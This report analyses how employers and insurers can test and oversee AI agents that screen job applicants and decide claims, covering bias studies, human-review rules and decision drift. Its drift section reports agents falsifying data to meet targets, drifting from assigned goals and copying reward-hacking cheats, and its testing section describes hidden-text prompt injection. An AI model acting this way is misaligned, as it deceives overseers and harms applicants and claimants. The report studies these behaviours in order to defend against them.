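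People drop out at some stages of the chain. In an experiment reported in *Better Together* (2025), a company invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to an AI interview, and 1,108 completed it. If older applicants dropped out more often, a test that began with the completed interviews would not detect the difference.

Good overall figures can also hide problems. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of a seven-stage public employment system with about 497,000 records of candidates matched to vacancies. The groups looked equal overall, but disparities appeared at particular salary levels and ages, and for some combinations of characteristics.

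### Paired tests

An impact ratio cannot separate the agent's behaviour from real differences between applicants. A paired test removes those differences by giving the agent two copies of the same application, with only a name or another sign of group membership changed.

Only the pairs that get different decisions matter. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the first group's copy succeeds, and *c* the number in which only the second group's does, McNemar's test gives:

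*χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)*

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 pairs of applicants through each of 14 models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2023, advanced only the applicant with a typically White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The gap is statistically significant, since its χ² is about 186 and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

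If the retailer's agent marks down gaps in employment, a paired test won't detect it, because both copies have the same gap and only the name differs. The impact ratio could reveal the resulting harm to women, so a deployer needs both tests.

### What experiments on hiring have found

Early studies mostly found familiar prejudices. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in 11%. Another 2024 study found that GPT-4 ranked CVs lower when they listed disability-related awards.

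Many newer models favour Black or female applicants. Gao and colleagues found that every model they tested from 2024 onwards either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points. Ten of the 12 newer models they tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap. A gap that favours Black or female applicants is still a legal problem under Title VII.

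These gaps can grow when the test becomes more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that telling models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet not to discriminate worked in simple tests. But when they added a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates. A mention of Morehouse College, where Derek Mobley studied, could also affect a model's decisions.

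The models' written reasoning contained neutral justifications for the biased decisions, so reading an agent's explanations is no substitute for a paired test. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5% by editing the model's internal representation of race and gender. An employer that rents a closed model usually cannot make such edits.

Other experiments still find disadvantages for women and minorities:

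- **Pay.** Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary. The male versions got estimates 1% to 2.8% higher on average. Part of the gap came from stereotyped adjectives that the researchers had added, but names, titles and pronouns alone also had an effect in some models.
- **Job adverts.** *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that assertive wording in an advert lowered six models' scores for women, and that coded exclusionary wording lowered scores for non-White candidates. Explicit labels for race and gender caused most of the effect, and real CVs rarely have those.
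- **Age.** Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten open models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The finished models were 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants. They also agreed with one another more, so the share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

If employers' models share the same bias, applying elsewhere after one bad decision helps an applicant less, and no single employer can detect this harm.

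The studies disagree partly because they test different models on different tasks, such as deciding whether to interview someone or suggesting a salary. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two CV-screening studies that disagree even though both tested the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found neither. An employer therefore cannot infer the direction of its agent's bias from published research. It has to test the exact model and prompt it will use, on the type of job it is filling.

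### The experiment on AI interviewers

The largest field experiment tested an AI that interviewed job applicants but did not decide whom to hire. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports on a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with standardised test results, and made the hiring decisions.

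Applicants assigned to an AI interviewer got job offers in 9.73% of cases, compared with 8.70% for those assigned to a human. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month, so the extra offers do not seem to have gone to unsuitable people. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), a later version of the study, adds that the hired workers were no less productive. The AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more relevant information.

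The random assignment makes this strong evidence that an AI can conduct such interviews well. It is weaker evidence on fairness. Applicants reported gender discrimination less often after an AI interview (3.30% against 5.98%), but that measures their perceptions, not whether men and women of equal ability got equal results. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. Another employer should check which applicants are affected.

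Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended. He also thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

### Testing insurers that do not record race

An insurer can run its own paired test by submitting the same water damage claim under different names, or in fluent and broken English, and comparing the payment, the waiting time and the number of documents the agent requests. Such a test is useful because the experiments on hiring do not show how an agent treats claimants, and the main results of *InsClaimBench* concern accuracy, not differences between groups.

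Measuring real outcomes by race is harder, because insurers often don't record it. Two years after Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021), the law on insurers' algorithms that also covers claims, the state's insurance regulator drafted a test, though only for life insurance applications. Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* sets out these steps:

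1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their first name, surname and address, with a statistical method called BIFSG.
2. Fit a logistic regression, which models the odds of approval. It compares Hispanic, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with White ones, and may adjust for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of policy.
3. If a difference is significant at 5%, check whether it is at least five percentage points. If not, stop.
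4. Otherwise, fit one model without the race estimates and one with them. If the weight on an outside data source changes, treat that source as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem.

Step 4 is based on the idea that if a credit score gets less weight once race is added to the model, the score was partly standing in for race. But the draft treats any change in weight as evidence of this, and weights nearly always shift a little by chance.

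The American Academy of Actuaries warned Colorado that statistical significance depends heavily on sample size, so small insurers could pass because they have few customers. Errors in the race estimates can also hide a gap. Suppose the true approval rate is 7 points lower for Black applicants than for White applicants. If 80% of the people labelled Black are Black, 10% of those labelled White are Black, and everyone else is White, the measured gap is (0.8 − 0.1) × 7, or 4.9 points, and the insurer could stop at step 3.

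The five-point threshold would also work badly for claims, because insurers approve most of them. If an insurer pays 97% of White customers' claims and 93% of Black customers' claims, the gap is only 4 points and the impact ratio is 0.96. Yet the insurer refuses Black customers' claims more than twice as often (7% compared with 3%). A test for claims should compare refusal rates as well.

Colorado has not adopted a testing method. Its broader governance rule has covered motor and health insurers since October 2025, and Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) notes that they must correct any unfair racial discrimination that quantitative testing detects. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Colorado Division of Insurance told life insurers that it expected their reports after 2025 to describe such testing. But a version reissued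 in June 2026 waives this expectation for life, motor and health insurers until the state adopts testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

Connecticut may move sooner. A proposal there would require ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and would also require insurers to have ways of halting unauthorised AI actions, according to a 4 December report (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

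### Repeated runs, wrong policies and persuasive text

An agent can give different answers to the same case, so one run per case is not enough. If it wrongly refuses a claim one time in ten, a single run will miss the error 90% of the time, and ten runs will miss it 35% of the time. Bone and colleagues ran each comparison 20 times and swapped the order of the two candidates halfway, because some models favour whichever comes first. Gao and colleagues used a setting that removes most of the randomness, which makes results easier to compare but does not show how much an agent's answers would vary on its normal settings.

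Random variation also affects paired tests. If rerunning an identical application changes the decision 4% of the time, differences in 4% of pairs are not evidence of bias unless they consistently favour one group.

An agent can also reason correctly from the wrong document. *InsClaimBench* gives the model a complete claim file, so it does not test whether an agent can find the right policy. To test this, an insurer should fill the test system with near-duplicates, such as last year's wording, another state's version and the policy of a customer with the same name, and record which document the agent opened separately from whether its decision was right. If both versions of Laura's policy cover spoiled food, the agent may pay her correctly from the old one and then get the next customer's claim wrong.

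Applicants and claimants write much of what the agent reads, and some will try to influence its decisions. A job applicant can use white text on a white page to tell the agent to rank her first. A claimant can write that a manager has already approved payment. The tester should add such text to cases that deserve refusal and see whether any decision changes.

Applicants can also gain an advantage without cheating. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs written by people before AI writing tools were common, had several models rewrite them, and asked the models to choose between versions. Most models preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The measured bias ranged from 67% to 82% across major models.

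In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the CV, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, cut the bias by 17% to 63%. An employer can test for this bias by having its agent's model rewrite a sample of CVs without adding facts, then checking whether they rise in the ranking.

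### Conditions for refusing to launch

The deployer should set its launch conditions before anyone sees the results, when nobody yet knows which ones the agent will fail. For Laura's insurer, they might look like this:

| What the test measures | Do not launch if |
|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | The agent refuses a larger share of valid claims than staff do on the same cases |
| Severe errors | There is even one in 300 cases |
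| Differences between groups | One group gets significantly more wrongful refusals, or the gap is large and the sample too small to judge |
| Repeated runs | More than 1% of claims get different decisions in ten runs |
| Documents | Any decision relies on the wrong policy |
| Persuasive text | A hidden instruction changes any decision |

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, and an insurer deciding on cancer treatment should be stricter than one paying for spoiled food. Even if the agent makes no severe errors in 300 test cases, its true rate of severe errors could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would make 1,000 severe errors a year if it decided 100,000 claims.

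An agent that fails its test may still be safe for a smaller job, such as approving simple claims and sending the rest to staff. The insurer should then test the whole arrangement, including how long customers wait if their claims go to staff. If the developer instead changes the prompt and asks for a retest, the insurer needs new cases, because the new prompt may work only on the old ones.

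## Setting up human review that can change outcomes

Even an agent that passes its tests will make some wrong decisions, and deployers usually rely on a person to catch them. That person needs the authority, information and time to change a decision. Lawmakers have concentrated on authority and information, and neither Colorado's new act nor the EU AI Act sets a minimum time per case.

### Colorado's definition

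In Senate Bill 26-189, the Colorado General Assembly wrote an unusually detailed definition of "meaningful human review", which applies from 1 January 2027. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must also:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- "not default to the system output"
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its important limitations, the categories of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

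In Laura's case, the primary evidence would be the storm record and the power company's outage notice, not the agent's summary of them. The ban on defaulting to the agent's decision is the hardest part to check, because a reviewer who carefully confirms 50 correct refusals leaves the same 50 sign-offs as one who never opened a file.

The definition covers review that a person can request after an adverse outcome, which the deployer must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Most insurers are exempt. The list is still a good specification for routine checks an organisation makes before it sends a decision, because a reviewer who lacks any item on it will struggle to correct a mistake.

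### What the attorney general's drafts add

The attorney general must adopt rules that clarify this right. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, came out in August 2026. It would require, "whenever feasible", a reviewer who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the deployer would have to prevent retaliation. The reviewer would need more expertise where the harm is greater.

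The August draft also forbids automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review, so a deployer could not have a second agent check the first. Reasons for the result must be specific to the evidence, and the deployer must keep timestamps, a written justification and a list of the evidence available. The timestamps could matter most, because they would show an investigator how long each review took.

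In a weaker example from the draft, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer confirms that the software worked and that her credit score was below the cut-off, and may stop there without examining the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence. If her score was low because a credit bureau had added a stranger's debt to her file, checking the software would not reveal the error. The draft tells reviewers to look at new evidence when the system lacked important information, but the customer would have to know about the debt and mention it.

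In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the Colorado Attorney General promised a revised draft by 23 September. The draft appeared on 6 October, and the public hearing was held on 26 October. The act requires final rules by 1 January, but none appear to have been adopted by early December. Until they are, a deployer should base its human review on the statute and use the drafts as a guide.

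Business groups want less detailed requirements. SIFMA, the securities industry group, argues that a reviewer's competence and authority should matter, not their separation from the original decision-maker. A small firm may have no separate reviewer, but the words "whenever feasible" already allow for that. When a firm has a choice, a separate reviewer is better because people tend to defend their own decisions.

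NetChoice, the technology trade group, wants the number of decisions, the cost and the supply of qualified reviewers to count in deciding what is commercially reasonable. The August draft already lists cost, the deployer's size and the availability of reviewers, along with how serious and reversible the harm is. It rightly leaves out the number of decisions, since a company that can decide 100,000 cases a year only by using an agent should not be able to cite that volume as a reason not to review them.

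Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says the October draft is still too prescriptive because the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. This description of the statute omits its duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. Crenshaw argues more convincingly that if the state presumes an agent influenced every decision that matches its output, employers gain less from having a person review the decision first. However, the draft accepts an independent review of substantial information as evidence against the presumption, so careful employers would still benefit.

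Consumer advocates such as EPIC think the drafts are too weak. In the August text on human review, the phrases "whenever feasible" and "commercially reasonable" give deployers the most discretion. The draft limits "commercially reasonable" by putting the burden of proof on the deployer. It also presumes that a review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need, such as housing.

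### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 will apply to the high-risk systems on the Act's list from 2 December 2027. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and under Article 26 the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

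Colorado's definition describes one person's review of one decision. Article 14 concerns oversight of the whole system and generally does not require anyone to check each decision, so an employer could comply while a recruiter looks at only some of the rejections. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, Article 14 usually requires two competent people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

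Article 14 also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, whereas Colorado's act only implies this problem. Awareness is a modest requirement, and a deployer might try to meet it with an hour of training.

### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The privacy think tank FPF (2026) told Colorado that a reviewer who understands an output and can override it "serves as a checkpoint, catching errors". Human review at Cigna, a large American health insurer, is the best-known example of a checkpoint that apparently caught very little.

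In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx. It checked whether the test or procedure on a claim was on the company's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said staff could submit 50 denials in about ten seconds without opening the patient files.

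At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At 96 seconds each, they would have taken 8,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and was used for routine, low-cost tests. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. These points make the case less alarming, but patients still get the bill when their insurer refuses to pay after treatment. It is also unclear what the doctors' signatures added if the denials needed no medical judgement.

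Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. He found it plausible that, if an algorithm in effect decided what was medically necessary, Cigna had misread health plans that reserved those decisions for a medical director. The ruling did not decide whether the patients' allegations were true.

PxDx would not count as an agent, but the same thing could happen with an agent. Cigna's doctors had the qualifications and the formal authority to approve every claim. State laws that reserve medical denials to clinicians therefore protect patients only if the clinicians read the files.

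### Why reviewers follow the machine

More time would solve only part of the problem, because people also follow wrong advice while looking at evidence that contradicts it. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, its users missed it about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without an aid. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, about 65% of its users followed the recommendation.

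Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

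A University of Washington experiment tested the same tendency in hiring. Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, participants saw five CVs and chose three people to interview. Two applicants were White men, two were equally qualified Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants made some choices alone and others with recommendations from a simulated AI, which was either neutral or biased towards one racial group.

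Participants working alone or with a neutral AI chose White and non-White applicants at about the same rates. With a severely biased AI, they chose applicants from the group it favoured about 90% of the time, whichever group that was. The AI influenced some participants even when they thought its recommendations were poor. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

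The participants were not professional recruiters and nobody got a real job, so the 90% figure may not apply to real hiring. Because the candidates were equally qualified, it was reasonable to use the AI as a tie-breaker in any single round. The harm appears only across many rounds, when the same group keeps losing the ties. A recruiter who reviews applications one at a time could make the same mistake without making an obviously bad choice.

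Rare errors are harder to spot than common ones. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images similar to airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. If reviewing an agent's decisions works the same way, reviewers will catch a smaller share of its mistakes as the agent improves.

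### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies can therefore do harm. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm on the assumption that a reviewer will correct it, then blame the reviewer when the algorithm hurts someone.

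Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This process would have been useful in Arkansas, where the nurses who assessed disabled people could not change the hours of care that the state's formula produced.

There is also good evidence that human reviewers can do more than approve an algorithm's output, much of it from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In a 2022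 study of the same hotline, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and White children investigated would have been 20 percentage points if the algorithm alone had been followed, compared with 9 points under the staff's decisions. The smaller gap shows that staff did not simply follow the algorithm, though it does not prove that their decisions were right.

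The most important difference from the failures may be that the hotline staff had information the score did not use, including what the caller had just told them. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve on that benchmark when people were better than the AI at the task, and to fall short of it when the AI was better.

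Green is right that an organisation should have to show that its review works, but the evidence does not support giving up on review. In the InsClaimBench tests, claims experts decided far more cases correctly than the models did, so they should be able to improve on such an agent's decisions if they have time to read the file. A handler who can phone Laura or check the power company's outage map can also add information, but one who sees only the agent's summary has almost nothing to judge the claim by except the agent's own view.

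### The arithmetic of a reviewer's day

Suppose an agent recommends 300 denials a day and one person reviews them all in eight hours. She has 96 seconds for each, with no breaks. If 5% of the denials are wrong and she catches 40% of those, then:

*wrong denials sent = 300 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.40) = 9*

If the reviewer catches 40% of 15 wrong denials a day, she stops six and sends out nine, or about 2,250 a year over 250 working days. The 40% is an assumption, but it is not unusually low given how the radiologists did when the suggestion was wrong.

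The insurer could hire a second reviewer and give each of them 150 cases. If the extra time raised the catch rate to 70%, 4.5 wrong denials a day would still go out. Halving the agent's error rate would have the same effect with one reviewer, so the insurer should compare the cost of another salary with the cost of fixing the agent. Improving the agent is useful even when a person reviews its decisions. If the error rate fell to 1% and the reviewer, seeing fewer mistakes, caught only 20% of them, 2.4 wrong denials a day would go out.

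Reviewers can also change correct decisions. If this reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of the 285 correct denials, she makes nearly six mistaken payments a day. Her override rate would look healthy at roughly 4%, but only about half of her overrides would be right.

### Choosing a design

The figures in the table are for a hypothetical agent that handles 1,000 claims a day and recommends denying 300 of them, assuming that a reviewer needs six minutes to read a file properly. The reviewer with 96 seconds has about a quarter of that time.

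| Design | Cost per day | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Review every decision | 100 hours | Reviewers finish files faster than anyone could read them |
| Review only denials | 30 hours | The override rate is near zero, or wrongful payments grow unnoticed |
| Review a random tenth of decisions | 10 hours | The same error keeps turning up in later samples |
| Judge each denial before seeing the agent's answer | 30 hours, plus time to settle disagreements | Reviewers enter a first answer in seconds, or nearly always switch to the agent's |
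| Plant ten wrong denials among the real ones | 1 hour, plus preparing the cases | Reviewers catch planted errors much more often than real ones |
| Add a second reviewer for denials | Another 30 hours | The second reviewer almost never disagrees with the first |

Reviewing only denials is a sensible starting point for insurance, because a wrongful denial usually hurts the customer more than a wrongful payment hurts the insurer. In hiring, this approach saves reviewers almost no work, because nearly every decision is a rejection.

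A random sample is a good way to measure the agent's error rate, which the insurer needs to know to interpret everything else. It cannot protect most individuals, since nine out of ten wrong denials go out unseen. The sample has to be random because if the agent sends only the cases it is uncertain about, nobody will see the mistakes it makes confidently.

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's answer makes them more independent, but it can also make them less likely to seek a second opinion. In a 2022 experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. An insurer that uses this design should therefore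 send disagreements with the AI to a second reviewer instead of letting the first one settle them.

Airports have long tested screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screeners notice. An insurer could test a claims reviewer the same way by adding invented claims with wrong recommendations to the reviewer's queue, but it must remove them before any letter or payment goes out. Ten a day for 20 working days gives 200 invented claims. If the reviewer catches 80 of them, the catch rate for such errors is 40%, give or take about 7 percentage points. The invented claims need to resemble the agent's real mistakes, since reviewers will soon learn to spot obvious fakes.

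A second reviewer helps only if the two work independently, so the second should not see the first one's answer or the agent's. If each independently catches 40% of the wrong denials, 5.4 go out instead of nine. But when Skitka and colleagues repeated their flying task with two-person crews in 2000, the crews made automation errors as often as people working alone. Training on automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it did not help them notice problems the aid had not flagged.

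Managers should investigate an override rate near zero, but it doesn't prove that the review is failing. If 5% of denials in a random sample are wrong and the reviewer overturns one denial in 300, she is catching at most one error in 15. If the sample contains almost no errors, the same override rate may be fine. Managers also should not set a target for overrides. In a study of 15 companies that used a hiring test, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) found that managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner.

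When the override rate is low and reviewers also miss the planted errors, the insurer should first check the reviewers' workload and how managers treat reviewers who disagree with the agent. A reviewer with 80 cases a day instead of 300 would have six minutes for each. If the insurer cannot afford that, it can have the agent recommend fewer denials, or pay small claims that would cost more to review than to settle.

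## Detecting drift in the agent's decisions

Suppose an insurer's agent handles 5,000 claims a week and denies 8% of them. If that share gradually rises to 9%, the agent denies another 50 claims a week. Ten reviewers sharing the work would each see one extra denial a day, and probably none of them would notice the increase.

Drift is a change in how the agent decides similar cases. The denial rate alone can't show whether drift has occurred. The rate may rise because this month's claims are weaker, and it may stay steady even though the agent has changed which people it refuses.

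### What can change the decisions

| Cause | How it could change who is paid or hired | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model update by the vendor | The new model reads "sudden water damage" more strictly and stops paying for slow leaks | Monitoring of live model services; tests with invented CVs |
| Edited prompt or policy | A manager adds "be alert to fraud", and the agent starts refusing claims without receipts | Controlled tests |
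| Changed mix of cases | A storm brings more food claims, which the agent has always refused more often | Arithmetic |
| Accumulated memory | Notes about two bad hires from one college lower the next graduate's rank | Simulations |
| Learning from reviewers' approvals | Hurried reviewers confirm wrong refusals, and the agent treats them as precedents | Simulations of a similar process |
| Cost or speed target | The agent marks documents as missing so that it can close claims within a day | Simulated workplaces |
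| Agents copying one another | One agent skips a check, and others that read its files skip it too | Experiments on programming tasks |

A changed mix alters the totals without any drift, so the insurer has to separate it from the other six causes.

### Updates to the model

The best-known early evidence of drift comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version responded less well to prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same months.

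The same study found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites this as a change without a new version number, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the study explicitly compared two different versions. The distinction matters because a deployer can avoid an announced change by staying on the old version while the vendor still offers it.

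Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes. They sent the letter "x" to 189 live model services from ten companies every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of possible first words in the reply. They found 37 sudden shifts at seven companies, and none in OpenAI's 19 services. Two companies declined to give details, though one said it regularly makes changes, and two others didn't reply.

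This monitoring was real rather than simulated, but it cannot show what changed. A company might have replaced the model, compressed it to save money or moved it to different hardware. No one tested whether a shift would have altered a decision about a person.

Updating the AI model used in hiring could change who gets an interview, even if the employer keeps the same criteria. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues using invented CVs, Meta's small Llama 3.1 model favoured applicants with typically Black names by 3.01 percentage points, while the larger Llama 3.3 had no significant racial gap but favoured women.

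### Prompts, memory and approvals

A prompt edit can have effects its author did not intend. Studies cited by Keita and colleagues found that fairness instructions reduced disability bias in one experiment but only hid bias in another. Unauthorised edits also happen. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of xAI's chatbot, Grok. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

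An agent with long-term memory can change even if nobody edits anything. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, simulated 100 interactions with agents built on six models. Some of the users' requests contained biased stories, such as one blaming a setback on a particular group. Every 20 interactions, the researchers asked the agents for judgements such as a salary level or a credit score, changing only the person's group. Bias grew over time and spread to unrelated subjects. A standing instruction to be fair gave only limited, short-lived protection. Labelling each memory for fairness before storing it cut the build-up by more than half. Because the researchers supplied the bias, the experiment cannot show how fast it would build up in an ordinary office.

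*Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) describes a hiring assistant that infers recruiters' changing priorities from their actions over several sessions. The assistant could save a recruiter from repeating herself, but it could also learn her prejudices, or her habit of approving the candidates at the top of the list when she is busy.

In claims, the reviewer who misses nine wrong denials a day could compound the agent's errors. All nine enter the agent's memory as approved decisions, which makes the agent more likely to refuse the next similar claim. When she approves that refusal, it becomes another precedent.

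In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that could see which past actions had earned good ratings. In more than 60% of 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had scored well, even when it harmed the customer or the company. One service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested. An insurer's agent that learned from reviewers' approvals could instead drift towards refusing claims if reviewers rarely questioned refusals.

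### Pressure and targets

"Goal drift" is a narrower problem in which an agent gradually abandons its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents run a simulated investment fund with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, while emails and news stories pushed them towards the other goal. A drift score from 0 to 1 measured how far each agent's investments had moved from its goal, compared with an agent under no pressure. When the prompt only told them to maximise profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift fell significantly when the prompt told them to ignore emissions completely.

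In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds of the same simulation. But when they took over from an older model that had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. An insurer that replaces its claims agent should therefore consider carefully whether to give the new agent the old one's working notes.

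Menon and colleagues also simulated an emergency room in which the agent was instructed to put insured patients first but was pressured to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed the instruction or returned to it after taking over from the older model. The drift score counted treating the sickest patient first as a failure, so a low score shows that the agent followed its instruction, not that it made good decisions.

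*Agent Drift* (2026) projects that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. The projection comes from simulated workflows, so it is not a sound basis for deciding how often to check a real agent.

A new target can change an agent's decisions immediately. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated work tasks in which a performance target conflicted with a rule. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and described this as correcting data errors.

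Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 committed them in 62.8% of its runs. Newer versions did worse than their predecessors in four model families and better in five, so an insurer cannot assume that an update will make its agent more honest about targets. Before telling an agent to close every claim within a day, the insurer should check that the agent can meet that deadline honestly.

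### Agents that copy one another

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed several tests, including a faulty one that correct code failed. The instructions forbade cheating. Cheating rose from 7% of agents working alone to 94% of agents who worked in teams and could see a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

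Cheating spread among the agents even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning, and two after a second warning.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, agents that had seen cheating accepted were more likely to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation, but the difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

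All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Honest code could never pass the faulty test, whereas a claims agent can usually refer a difficult file to a person. The closest equivalent to that test would be a system that requires a cause of loss before a claim can be closed. An agent that didn't know the cause might invent one, and other agents might copy it. If that happens, the insurer should move the bad files out of the agents' reach and keep them for its auditors, since labelling them "rejected" may not stop the copying.

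### No documented case in claims or hiring

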